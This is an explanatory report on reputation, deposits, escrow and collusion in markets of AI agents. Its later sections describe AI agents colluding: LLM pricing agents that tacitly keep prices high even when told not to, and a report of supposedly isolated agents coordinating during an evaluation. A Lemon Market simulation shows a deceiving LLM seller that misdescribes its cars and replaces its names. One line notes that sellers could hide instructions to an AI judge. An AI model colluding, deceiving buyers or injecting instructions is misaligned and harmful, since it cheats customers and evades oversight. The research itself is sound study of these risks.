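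The links in Bazaar represent the value of successful past deals. Suppose the flow from the firm to the parser is 10 and the firm orders $8 of work. Bazaar holds 8 of that capacity along the routes it used. If the firm orders another $8 before reporting on the first job, only 2 is left and Bazaar flags the order. Good feedback releases the hold and adds a direct link of 8 between the firm and the parser. Neutral feedback, or none by the deadline, only releases the hold. Bad feedback permanently removes the 8.

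Cheats can therefore take no more from honest users than the value of the cheats' earlier successful deals with those users, if the marketplace blocks flagged purchases and victims report fraud. Without this block, a seller could cheat dozens of customers before the first complaint arrived. Post and colleagues mention an eBay user who created 260 accounts and stole more than $717,000.

In a test on 90 days of feedback from eBay's British site, covering 8.9 million purchases, Bazaar wrongly flagged between 1.1 and 4.7 per cent of good transactions, depending on the category. The simulation included only users with at least five transactions, so the rate for newcomers would probably be higher. Bazaar would also have flagged an estimated £164,792 of sales that ended in bad feedback, about 36 per cent of the total.

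An auction site's operator can put capacity on hold because it sees every purchase, but many agent markets have no such operator. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a program on a blockchain instead. Each directed link shows how many dollars of trust one agent extends to another. To make a payment, the buyer submits one or more routes with enough unused capacity. Anyone can search for routes outside the blockchain, which is much cheaper, and the program checks only the ones submitted.

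The program checks the capacity, transfers the money and reserves the capacity in a single step. Suppose honest agents extend $20 of trust to a group of cheats, and two honest buyers try to pay the group $15 each at the same moment. The blockchain puts the payments in order, so the first reserves $15 and the second fails because only $5 remains. At any moment, honest agents can lose at most the total trust they extend to the cheats, however many fake identities the cheats create inside the group.

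The feedback rules are nearly the same as Bazaar's. They let a malicious buyer route payments through honest agents to an accomplice and then complain, which destroys trust along the route. But the buyer can only reach the honest part of the network through links it gets by paying honest sellers, and its complaints use up those links too. If routes can have at most six links, each dollar it pays to honest agents lets it destroy at most $5 of trust between them. The buyer can also tie up capacity repeatedly by leaving payments open until the feedback deadline. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

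In the tests, honest agents' exposure stayed at the limit even with 10,000 fake identities. Two limits based on global reputation totals allowed 10,000 times as much exposure. Both results follow from the rules themselves, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

To test whether honest payments get through, which is the harder question, Zhang and colleagues built a network from Ethereum payments between owners of registered agents, assuming that every past payment came from a satisfied customer. The network had 1,055 owners and 1,628 links, and only 1.8 per cent of ordered pairs of owners had any route between them. They sampled 100 pairs that had a route and tried payments of no more than about $12. Half went through when each route could have up to ten links and each payment could use up to eight routes. With the same limits, every payment went through on a denser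 artificial network of 8,192 agents.

The Ethereum network is also fragile, since removing the five most important links cut off 30 per cent of the connected pairs. Approving a payment over a single link on Ethereum costs 4 to 21 cents, which would be reasonable for the firm's $80 order but not for a two-cent page.

### Whether a payment shows quality

Customers usually pay before they can judge the work. In Anduin's data, 51 per cent of buyer–seller pairs had only one payment between them. Anduin has no way to record a complaint, so an honest customer who pays once, gets invented figures and never returns still raises the seller's score. A test based on which sellers buyers choose next can't reveal this, because it doesn't measure the quality of the work.

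Repeat purchases are better evidence. Amplified flow was most accurate, at 25.5 per cent, when Ramji and colleagues measured each link by the number of different days on which the buyer had paid. An attacker would also have to spread its payments over time. The researchers left this version out of their main attack tests because they couldn't estimate how much waiting would cost the attacker. This version still wouldn't detect a bad parser if its customers never check its figures.

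AgentValve and Bazaar can use a complaint only if the customer notices the problem before the deadline. Otherwise the seller's capacity becomes available again, and the seller can take the same amount from someone else. AgentValve limits how much honest agents can lose at any one moment, but their total losses over a year can be much higher. If a customer mistakes invented figures for good work and leaves positive feedback, the seller's limit rises.

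People also pay for reasons unrelated to quality. One of the largest jumps in x402 payments, in October 2025, coincided with the launch of a token that people could create by paying. In *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, Shi and Joo (2025) imagine a spam service that promises free tokens and collects $10,000, one dollar from each of 10,000 new accounts, while a good background-check service collects $5,000 from 50 experienced traders. Their method, TraceRank, gives some accounts a starting reputation based on outside evidence, such as trading performance, and gives more weight to payments from them. The new accounts start with a reputation of zero, so their payments add nothing to the spam service's reputation.

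Shi and Joo report no test results, and their formula lets a rival lower a service's score by paying it from accounts with no reputation. This works because the score is partly a weighted average of the payers' reputations. If the 50 traders paid $100 each, a rival could roughly halve the background-check service's score by sending it about $232 in one-cent payments from new accounts. Maximum flow doesn't have this problem, because an extra payment can't reduce the flow along existing routes.

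### How newcomers get in

Anduin can't rank anything for a buyer that has never paid anyone, and it can't score a new seller until a customer with the right connections tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start from an approved list, which makes whoever runs the list a gatekeeper.

Even buyers with a history may find few routes. Among the 40 largest x402 recipients that Ling and colleagues studied, the typical pair had no customers in common. Ramji and colleagues found a route to the next seller for 91 per cent of their 813 buyers, but these were among the most active, so the share among all buyers is probably lower.

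Bazaar lets existing users vouch for a friend, but they lose some of their own links if the friend cheats. A newcomer without friends can deposit money with the marketplace in exchange for links of the same value. AgentValve instead charges new sellers a nonrefundable fee. A seller that pays $50 gets $50 of trust from a "TrustRoot", an agent that the system assumes is honest. A cheat that pays $50 and then takes $50 from a customer only breaks even, unless the customer fails to complain in time. New buyers can also make their first payment through a TrustRoot. Someone has to choose the TrustRoots, as with EigenTrust's pre-trusted participants, and each TrustRoot has a limited budget for newcomers. All of these rules give established sellers an advantage.

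### When a known seller is corrupt

Suppose a cheat buys the data vendor that the firm has already paid $10. To promote its own parser, the new owner creates 100 fake buyers, and each pays $10 to the vendor and $10 to the parser. All the money returns to the owner, and the fees for the 200 payments total $3.40 at Anduin's assumed rate.

Under strict flow, the parser gains at most 10, because the firm's own payment to the vendor still limits the flow. Under summed or amplified flow, each fake buyer adds another 10, so the parser scores 1,000. The two rules that work well for ranking give no protection when one known seller is corrupt. A buyer could limit the gain again by capping how much any single known seller contributes to a score, but Ramji and colleagues didn't test this.

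Instead of buying an established company, the cheat can become a known seller by selling the firm something useful for a dollar. After that, 100 fake buyers would add 100 to its parser's score for the same $3.40. An honest seller that gives refunds may unintentionally help a cheat, because a refunded payment still counts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in AgentValve.

AgentValve still limits losses if an ordinary trusted agent turns bad, but the limit is much higher. If honest agents extend $5,000 of trust to the vendor, whoever buys the vendor can take up to $5,000 before complaints use up that trust. A corrupt TrustRoot would be worse because it can also pass trust to newcomers, and the proof assumes that every TrustRoot is honest.

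### The cost in privacy

Whoever calculates these scores has to see who paid whom. Bazaar's operator can see every transaction, and so can anyone if the payments are on a public blockchain. *A402* (2026) lists this visibility as a limitation of x402 because it compromises business privacy. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), each payment request also includes the web address of the purchase, a description and a reason. The seller and the facilitator receive these in plain text. If the firm's agent fills in the reason carelessly, the facilitator can read which forty companies the firm is researching.

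The firm could hide its spending from the public by using a new account for each purchase, but a new account has no known sellers, so every parser in the registry would score zero.

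## Stopping a cheat from returning under a new name

Suppose the parser invents revenue figures for all forty companies and loses all its customers after the firm and other victims rate it badly. Its owner can whitewash the record by registering the same software under another name. Unlike a Sybil attack, this needs only one identity at a time, so limiting each owner to one active account doesn't prevent it if the owner can close that account and open another.

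### What free names cost honest newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates how much cooperation is possible when anyone can change names for free. In its model, traders meet in random pairs and everyone can see the full record of every name. The payoffs are the same as in Loiseau's game, where a trader that cheats an honest partner earns 2 instead of 1 and the partner loses 1. In each round a share α of the traders leaves and newcomers replace them, so the average trader stays for 1/α rounds.

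If traders can't change their names, a mild rule keeps everyone honest. Each trader cheats anyone who broke the rule in the last round and deals honestly with everyone else. The rule fails when new names are free, because a trader can cheat, take a new name and be treated honestly as a newcomer.

The traders could instead agree to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats. In theory this deters cheating, because a trader that cheated would lose all its future income. But one malicious trader or one accidental error would end the market, and in a large market somebody makes an error almost every round.

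A sturdier arrangement is for newcomers to pay dues. When an established trader meets a newcomer, the newcomer deals honestly and the established trader cheats it with probability q. A trader that cheats out of turn gains 1 now. With probability 1 − α it is still in the market next round, where it has to trade as a newcomer. If it meets an established trader and dues apply, it loses 1 instead of earning 1, a difference of 2. If it meets another newcomer, it misses the chance to collect dues itself, which costs it 1. About a share α of traders are newcomers, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

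(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1.

If the average trader stays for ten rounds, q has to be at least 0.585, and average earnings fall from 1 a round to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. If the average trader stays for only four rounds, earnings fall to 0.86, so the loss is larger in a market where agents come and go quickly.

Established traders must be better off than newcomers, or some of them would cheat and return under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that gap is to let established traders take something from newcomers, because part of what a newcomer loses then goes to someone else. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large market with occasional errors. Giving newcomers only tiny jobs at first is more wasteful, since nobody gains from the trade that doesn't happen.

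A newcomer's dues can be less favorable terms of trade, with no fraud involved. On eBay, new sellers may have to accept lower prices, and in an online market for game cards, the trader without a record had to send their card first. A new parser could charge one cent a page instead of two, or let buyers check the work before they pay.

Honest newcomers start with the same disadvantages as returning cheats because nobody can tell the two apart. Friedman and Resnick describe an online group of about 400 parents of premature babies where a supposed 15-year-old turned out to be an impostor. The members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were real parents, and suspicion of newcomers put off some genuine ones.

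### Entry fees and names that nobody can replace

A market can charge an entry fee in place of dues. If it shares the fees equally among everyone who trades, an honest trader who stays for the average time gets its money back, while a cheat pays again for each new name. But a trader who leaves early loses part of its fee, and the payments give people a reason to stay registered when they no longer need the market.

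The fee also has to deter rich cheats without excluding poor newcomers, which may be impossible. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, an honest trader can expect a total payoff of 10. A fee of 1 cancels out a payoff of 1 for a poor trader, but rich traders care only a hundredth as much about money. The fee would have to be more than 100 to outweigh a rich trader's gain of 1 from cheating, and no poor trader would pay that much for a payoff of 10.

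"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors giving each person one free name that they can't replace, called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. The issuer uses a blind signature, which the paper explains with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a letter and seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper. The issuer checks the applicant's identity and confirms that they haven't had a name before, then signs the outside of the envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, so the applicant has a signed name that the issuer has never seen. Today's personhood credentials give a similar result by other means.

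Sellers could still use ordinary names, but buyers would distrust anyone who did, so honest sellers would choose permanent ones. They would pay no dues or fees. A cheat could return only by borrowing someone else's identity or, in a market that accepts companies as owners, by registering another company.

Somebody has to decide how many markets each permanent name covers. If the parser's owner has one name for all agent markets, a fraud in one counts against it in the others, but anyone can also link its activity across them. Each market can have only one issuer of names, unless issuers share their lists of applicants. Friedman and Resnick suggested auctioning the monopoly on issuing names and auditing the winner.

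A trader that can't replace its name also has a hard time escaping a bad record it doesn't deserve. Their own rule punishes a trader for only one round, and a score that counts only recent ratings would also let it recover.

### The Lemon Market experiment

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested whitewashing with language models in a simulation called the Lemon Market. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. Across runs, a single deceiver controlled zero, three, six or nine of the sellers. All its cars were in poor condition, but it advertised them as better and wrote each seller's listings in a different style.

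Each buyer saw up to five random listings with a description, a price and, in the runs described here, the seller's score. It could buy one car per round and then vote on whether the description was accurate. A seller's score was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When the score of one of the deceiver's names fell below 0.3, the deceiver dropped that name and got a new one with a score of 0.8.

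Gemini 3 Flash ran all the sellers, while the buyers ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT 5.4. When the deceiver controlled three of the twelve sellers, it took less than 5 per cent of revenue, whichever model the buyers used. Its share rose to between 10 and 17 per cent when it controlled nine, but that was still far below its three-quarters share of the sellers, so the buyers were avoiding most of its cars. They also bought less overall. Bids fell from about ten a round when the deceiver controlled three sellers to six when it controlled nine, perhaps partly because only three honest sellers were left.

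Buyers could have used the scores to do better. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while the deceiver's averaged between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues found that the buyers didn't use this difference consistently.

They then gave Gemini buyers a more sceptical prompt. It listed typical prices for each quality of car, warned that some sellers misrepresent their cars and told buyers to weigh the description against the score and their own past purchases. With six false sellers, the new prompt cut the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30 per cent and hardly changed the amount of trade. Buyers went from heavy losses to nearly breaking even. Some of the benefit may have come from the price list, which real buyers might not have.

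Training had a smaller measured effect. Karten and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning and placed one trained buyer among eleven untrained ones. Its detection rate for false sellers rose from 88 to 92 per cent, while their number increased from three to about seven. The rate varied between 87 and 95 per cent during training, so the four-point gain could be chance, although holding steady in a harder market is also an improvement. The trained buyer's rate of purchases from honest sellers was only 17 to 33 per cent, so it seems to have passed up many good cars.

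Each setting was run only three times, so small differences between the models may be due to chance. The starting score matters more, because each time the deceiver replaced a name, its score jumped from below 0.3 to 0.8 without penalty. If newcomers started at 0.3, replacing a name would gain it almost nothing. The experiment can't show how much such a rule would harm honest newcomers, because all the honest sellers were there from the start. The threshold and starting score also stayed the same throughout, so the results don't separate the effect of replacing names from that of running several at once.

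### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

The deceiver in the Lemon Market sold bad cars from the first round. A more patient cheat would do good work until customers trusted it with large orders, then steal as much as it could and start again. Gatta and colleagues model that decision. In each period the seller either works honestly or cheats once and returns with a fresh name. The model uses these quantities:

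- v is the seller's volume, the money that customers entrust to it in one period. It rises with the seller's average score and with the length of the record behind that score.
- θ is the share of the volume that the seller could steal.
- f is its fee for honest work, as a share of volume.
- s is its stake, also as a share of volume. A cheat loses all of it.
- R is the cost of re-entering the market after cheating.
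- a is the cost of capital, meaning what the seller gives up in each period for every dollar it has locked in the stake.

If the seller cheats, it makes (θ − s)v − R this period. If it works honestly, it makes fv − asv, ignoring the cost of doing the work well. Cheating therefore pays more this period when

(θ − s)v − R > fv − asv,

which is the same as

s < (θ − f − R/v) / (1 − a).

Suppose the volume is $1,000, half of it can be stolen, the fee is 5 per cent, re-entry costs $20 and capital costs 2 per cent. Without a stake, the seller makes $480 by cheating and $50 by working. A stake of (0.5 − 0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 44 per cent of volume, removes the temptation because the seller then makes about $41 either way.

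A flat re-entry cost has little effect on large sellers. At a volume of $100, the $20 cost is a serious loss and a stake of 26 per cent is enough, but at $10,000 the cost hardly matters and the stake has to be 46 per cent. A good reputation increases a seller's volume, so the same cost deters the seller less as its reputation improves.

### Adding the value of future business

The calculation so far leaves out the main reason to protect a reputation, which is the income it will bring later. Let δ again be the value of one period relative to the period before. If the seller's volume stays the same, working honestly forever is worth

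(f − as)v / (1 − δ).

A seller that cheats earns (θ − s)v − R now, plus δ times the value of starting over under a new name. That value depends on v₀, the volume that a new name attracts. Under the new name, the seller can work honestly or keep cheating and replacing its name, and it chooses whichever pays more.

With no stake and δ = 0.95, honest work is worth $50/0.05 = $1,000. If nobody hires newcomers, cheating is worth only $480, so reputation alone keeps the seller honest. But if a new name attracts $100 of business each period, the seller can cheat every time, stealing $50 and paying $20 to re-enter, for a profit of $30 a period. Those later thefts have a discounted value of $570, which brings the total value of cheating to $1,050, more than honest work.

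The table applies the model's formulas to the same example. It gives the smallest stake that keeps the $1,000 seller honest, for a patient seller with δ = 0.95 and an impatient one with δ = 0.8.

| Volume a fresh name attracts | Stake needed, patient seller | Stake needed, impatient seller |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | None | 26% |
| $100 | 2% | 28% |
| $500 | 38% | 40% |
| $1,000 | 44% | 44% |

If buyers trust a newcomer as much as an established seller, losing a reputation does a seller no harm, and the stake has to be 44 per cent again, however patient the seller is. If buyers give newcomers little business, a small stake or none is enough to deter a patient seller from cheating. Markets can therefore use deposits to replace some of the distrust that Friedman and Resnick described, but either one puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

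These figures assume that a seller's volume under a new name never grows. If the seller can rebuild its reputation quickly, cheating is more attractive and the stakes have to be larger.

Patience also determines whether a better reputation makes a seller more trustworthy. Without a stake, each extra dollar of volume lets the seller steal another 50 cents. If the seller stays honest, that dollar earns 5 cents every period, which is worth $1 to the patient seller and 25 cents to the impatient one. As volume grows, the patient seller has more reason to stay honest and the impatient one has more reason to cheat. Gatta and colleagues treat a seller with infrequent customers as impatient because it waits longer for each fee.

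They also compared a cheat that has to start over with one that keeps its old name at a lower score. In their numerical results, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the cheat had to start over, because a seller that keeps its name also keeps its long record. Proven fraud should therefore remove the benefit of the whole record instead of just adding one bad rating.

### Who decides that an agent has cheated

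Unlike an entry fee, a stake requires someone to judge participants' behaviour. Friedman and Resnick thought this a disadvantage on the internet, where people often distrust central authorities. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit a bond before it takes on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the victim or into an insurance pool.

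An overseer won't catch every fraud. If it catches a share p of them, and a cheat that escapes keeps both its stake and its name, the one-period threshold becomes

s = (θ − f − pR/v) / (p − a).

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, estimates p for different checks. Comparing hashes detects almost every swapped output, but almost no output with the right format and the wrong meaning. For the second kind of fraud, such as invented revenue figures, the paper puts p at 33 to 67 per cent when three agents do the same job and 70 to 90 per cent when a human reviews the work.

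In the example, the seller has to stake at least 49 per cent of volume if the overseer catches 90 per cent of frauds, and 67 per cent if it catches 67 per cent. If the overseer catches only 33 per cent, the stake rises to 143 per cent, which is more than customers entrust to the seller. Future business lowers these figures, but less than before, because a seller that cheats without being caught keeps its reputation.

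Overseers also punish honest sellers by mistake. With a 44 per cent stake, the honest seller makes about $41 a period and has $439 at risk. If the overseer wrongly takes the stake in more than about one period in eleven, the seller loses money by being honest. Even a lower error rate reduces the profit from honest work, which makes cheating relatively more attractive. If the overseer excused all accidental errors to avoid this, cheats would claim that their frauds were accidents.

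If the forfeited money goes to the customer who complained, a dishonest customer can profit from a false accusation. Putting it into a general pool removes this motive, but a real victim may then get nothing unless the pool also pays claims. Tomašev and colleagues note that AI judges need protection from manipulation, should come from independent bodies and should undergo strict performance tests. Without protection from manipulation, a seller could hide instructions to the judge in the work it submits.

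### Why large deposits keep out small honest agents

If capital costs 2 per cent a period, the 44 per cent stake costs the honest seller about $9 of its $50 fee each period. A small owner may have to borrow at a higher rate. At 10 per cent, the required stake rises to 48 per cent and costs almost $48, which leaves about $2 to pay for the work. Many small owners couldn't raise the money for the stake, but a rich cheat easily could, so the stake may do more to exclude small sellers than dishonest ones.

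Large stakes can also make honest work worse. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a seller improves its work to attract more volume later. A higher stake makes that volume less profitable, so raising the stake never increases the seller's effort and may reduce it. Gatta and colleagues advise setting the lowest stake that still deters fraud.

A market could lower the cost of capital by paying interest on the stake or by accepting assets that have few other uses, though a cheat may not much mind losing such assets. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests accepting computing credits as a deposit, or holding back an agent's pay until someone has verified its work. Holding back pay suits small owners better because they don't need money in advance, though they still have to cover their costs while they wait.

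Another option is to punish the owner without taking a deposit. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists permanently revoking an owner's right to deploy new agents among its penalties. An honest owner loses nothing unless someone accuses it wrongly, but then it could lose its whole business. The ban works only if the market can recognise a returning owner.

### Escrow under ERC-8183

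Escrow reduces the amount a cheat can steal. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a standard for escrow on Ethereum in which each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator. The firm would be the client and the parser would be the provider.

The firm creates the job, names the evaluator and sets a deadline. Once the two sides agree on a price of $80, the firm pays the money into a program on the blockchain. The firm can't take the money back on its own, so the parser can begin work without the risk that the firm will cancel. When the parser submits the work, the evaluator either approves it, which releases the payment, or rejects it, which returns the $80 to the firm. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

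A parser that submits nothing therefore earns nothing, whatever name it uses. But the result of every other job depends on the evaluator, whose decision is final because the standard has no process for disputes. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject anything, and they recommend reputation or staking for high-value jobs, which means someone has to judge the evaluator too.

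The client is allowed to be its own evaluator, so the firm could read the parser's figures, reject them, and keep both the figures and its $80. It could even do nothing and wait for the deadline. The parser's only protection would be to refuse such jobs or check the firm's record, but the firm can escape a bad record by returning under a new name, just as a seller can.

An outside evaluator may have the opposite bias, toward approval. In the standard's sample code, the evaluator receives a fee out of the payment if it approves a job and nothing if it rejects the job, so an evaluator with no reputation to protect would do best to approve everything. In the discussion thread for *ERC-8183*, the developer of an evaluation service on a test network describes switching from a proportional fee to a fixed fee per evaluation. The service doesn't require staking yet.

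For some tasks, a program can act as the evaluator, for example by checking a zero-knowledge proof. This works for a calculation with one correct result. It's much harder to write a program that checks whether the parser has interpreted a footnote about revenue correctly.

Escrow also protects only the money inside it. Crapis and colleagues describe a client that hires an agent to exchange one digital currency for another. An add-on program sends the client's capital to the agent at the start, and the agent must deposit the new currency before it can submit the job. If the agent disappears with the capital, the client gets back only the service fee. Similarly, the $80 refund would do little to make up for the firm's losses if it had already bought shares based on invented figures.

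### Insurance and legal liability

A court judgment can be much larger than any reasonable deposit, and a new agent name doesn't cancel it. In the one-period example without a stake, honest work pays as well as cheating if cheating costs the seller $450 in total. Re-entry already costs $20, so a $430 judgment would be enough if it were certain. If only one victim in ten won a case, it would have to be $4,300.

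Liability deters large frauds better than small ones, because few firms would sue over an $80 order. It also requires the victim to find an owner with money. An owner could run each agent through a separate company with no assets, and a judgment against such a company would be worthless.

When several agents contribute to the harm, the court has to decide which agent's owner should pay. The parser's owner might blame a sub-agent that supplied a bad file, and the firm's own agent might have ignored a warning. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity without dividing the blame among its employees. They suggest similar structures for groups of agents.

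Compulsory insurance could compensate victims when an owner has no money. The owner would pay a premium that depends on the agent's role and tasks, and the insurer would refuse to cover agents without adequate controls. Tomašev and colleagues see this as a way to make development safer as well as to compensate victims. A premium also ties up much less money than a deposit large enough to cover the worst loss.

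Insurers would still have to decide which claims are genuine. Friedman and Resnick warned that insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. If the firm knows that an insurer will cover losses from bad data, it has less reason to check the parser's figures. The insurer could leave part of each loss with the firm, but the firm would want other protection for that part.

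An insurer would have to identify an agent's owner and check the owner's past claims to stop a cheat from buying new cover under a new name. An honest owner with no history would probably pay a higher premium at first, much like the dues that newcomers pay in Friedman and Resnick's market.

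## How AI agents come to collude

Suppose the three rival parsers that charge two cents a page all do good work, and each spends one cent processing a page. If they were competing hard, one would offer 1.9 cents, another 1.8, and the price would fall towards one cent. There are several possible reasons why it hasn't.

The agents may be colluding explicitly, by messaging each other or through a go-between, such as a pricing service they all use. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) uses the term "hub-and-spoke" for collusion through a go-between. The agents may also be colluding tacitly, by watching each other's prices. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) points out that tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense, although the price may look much like a cartel's.

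If the three parsers are copies that secretly have one owner, that owner is setting its own price rather than forming a cartel, and the harm comes from hiding the shared ownership from buyers. Agents can also coordinate when everyone knows who owns them. For example, in August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that many supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another during an evaluation.

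### When a cartel holds

Suppose buyers order 30,000 pages a day from whichever parser is cheapest. At two cents a page, the three sellers make a total profit of $300 a day, or $100 each. If one seller cuts its price very slightly, it gets all the orders and makes almost $300 that day. The others cut their price to one cent the next day, and from then on nobody makes any profit. The seller that cut its price first has gained almost $200 once and loses $100 every day afterwards.

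In general, let n equal sellers of the same product share a total profit of π per period, and let δ again be the value of one period relative to the one before. A seller that keeps to the high price earns

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

A seller that undercuts earns π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price pays at least as well when π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ π, which simplifies to

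δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers can sustain a cartel if their discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Three need 0.67 and ten need 0.9, because each extra seller leaves the others with a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking the whole market. If the shares are unequal, the smallest seller has the strongest incentive to break the cartel. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a seller with market share s will stay in the cartel only if δ is at least 1 − s.

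This test is easy to pass for agents that change prices often. At 5 per cent interest a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth about 99.99 cents today, so with daily pricing the condition would hold for a cartel of more than 7,000 sellers. Such a large cartel is unlikely, however. The condition shows only that cheating would be unprofitable once everyone was charging the same high price. It doesn't explain how thousands of sellers would settle on that price without talking, and it assumes that they all notice a price cut by the next day and that no new seller enters the market.

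### How identities and public records can help a cartel

A parser could keep its listed price at two cents and quietly charge large customers 1.8. If its rivals took k days to find out, it would have the whole market for k days instead of one, and the condition would become

δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With three sellers and a ten-day delay, δ has to be at least 0.96 instead of 0.67. Public payment records can remove the delay. Tying ratings to payments on a blockchain prevents fake customers from inflating a score, but it also lets every parser see what its rivals really charge.

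A stable name helps the cartel decide whom to punish. The simplest punishment, in which everyone cuts prices to cost, doesn't require knowing who broke ranks. But it also hurts the loyal members, who would probably rather punish only the defector. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a particular rival's vessels. Agents could similarly offer discounts only to one parser's customers, or leave it false bad ratings. If the parser could return under a new name, its rivals would have to identify it again before they could target it.

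Rules against whitewashing, such as entry fees, deposits and low starting scores, can also help a cartel by slowing down newcomers. Newcomers undercut the cartel's high price and give its members less reason to protect it. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance each period that a newcomer will wipe out the cartel's profit even if no member cheats. With δ at 0.8, a seller should then value next period's profit at only 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 of this period's, which is too little to sustain collusion among three sellers.

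Publishing every price under a permanent name protects a market against fraud but weakens its protection against cartels. This isn't a good reason to go back to anonymous sellers, because invented revenue figures probably cost the firm more than an extra cent a page.

### Experiments with two sellers

Theory can identify which prices a group of sellers could sustain but not which one they will reach, so researchers run experiments in which software agents compete on price. The agents usually choose their prices at the same time, see the results and repeat this for hundreds of rounds. Their products differ slightly, so a more expensive seller loses only some of its customers. In a common version, there are two sellers, and each unit costs them $1. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more by changing its own price alone, is $1.473. A monopolist that owned both sellers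 would charge $1.925.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) tested pricing programs that used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each price by trial and error. The programs learned to hold prices above the competitive level without communicating, even when costs or demand differed between sellers. But Q-learning starts with random prices and takes a long time to improve, so few businesses would want to try it with real customers.

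Language models don't have this problem because they have already learned something about business in training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (first version 2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer told agents based on GPT-4 to maximise profit and let them keep notes between rounds. Prices rose above the competitive level, although nobody had told the agents to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes how the three researchers looked for reward and punishment. Each agent tended to raise or lower its price after its rival did the same. This is weak evidence of reward and punishment, since competing sellers also follow each other's prices to some extent. In a stronger test, the researchers inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning and reran the experiment from that point, and prices were significantly higher than in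 the original run.

More recent models collude without the notes. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, reports tests of a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two copies started near the competitive price of $1.473 and played 300 rounds, and the test was repeated 20 times. The average price was $1.669, and the sellers' profits were 44 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

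Telling the agents not to collude raised the average price to $1.90 and cut profits to 19 per cent of the way, so the instruction seems to have made the small model worse at pricing instead of more competitive. Similar instructions worked better with GPT-5.4.

### More sellers and unequal sellers

Most of these experiments pit two identical agents against each other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that differ. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and had access to their own prices, sales and profits, but not the formula that determined demand. The researchers made an agent patient or impatient by telling it to maximise profit over a long or short period.

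| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model (32 billion parameters), one smaller (14 billion) | 21% |
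| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results for four and five sellers fit the theory well. So does the effect of giving one seller less data, because a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't punish a price cut. Three sellers took longer than two to settle on a price, but that price was further above the competitive level. A difference in model size didn't help customers either, since the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues got broadly similar results with GPT-5-mini, which also responded to instructions to avoid collusion.

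How a business sets up its agent may matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested a market for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer, as in the cartel formula. Most ordinary learning programs eventually compete in this market. The researchers ran every pairing of seven such programs for ten million rounds. Setting aside one program, called UCB, 20 of the 21 pairings ended near the competitive price. When UCB played against itself, prices stayed near the maximum.

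Language model agents kept prices high in some set-ups but not in others. They kept prices high when they chose a price every round after reading the full history, including their rival's prices. In another set-up, an agent read a summary every 25 rounds and produced a set of probabilities, from which a program drew the next 25 prices. Two agents of this kind moved towards the competitive price. When one agent of each kind competed in the same market, one sometimes held a high price while the other sold just below it, and both charged more than cost.

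Bichler and colleagues found that having agents set a new price every round favours high prices. This weakens the earlier results somewhat, because the position paper and Keppo and colleagues both used this kind of set-up, basing their experiments on those of Fish and his co-authors. But setting a new price every round is also the obvious way to build a pricing agent when calls to the model are cheap.

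Sellers can also collude by dividing up a market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models decide how much of several products to make, with prices falling as output rose. Each seller could do well by specialising in some products and leaving the others to its rival. The researchers tested three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, for a total of 90 runs under each set of rules. With no rules against collusion, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the prompt made no reliable difference. The researchers also cite a 2025 study by Agrawal and colleagues that found similar risks in auctions.

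### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

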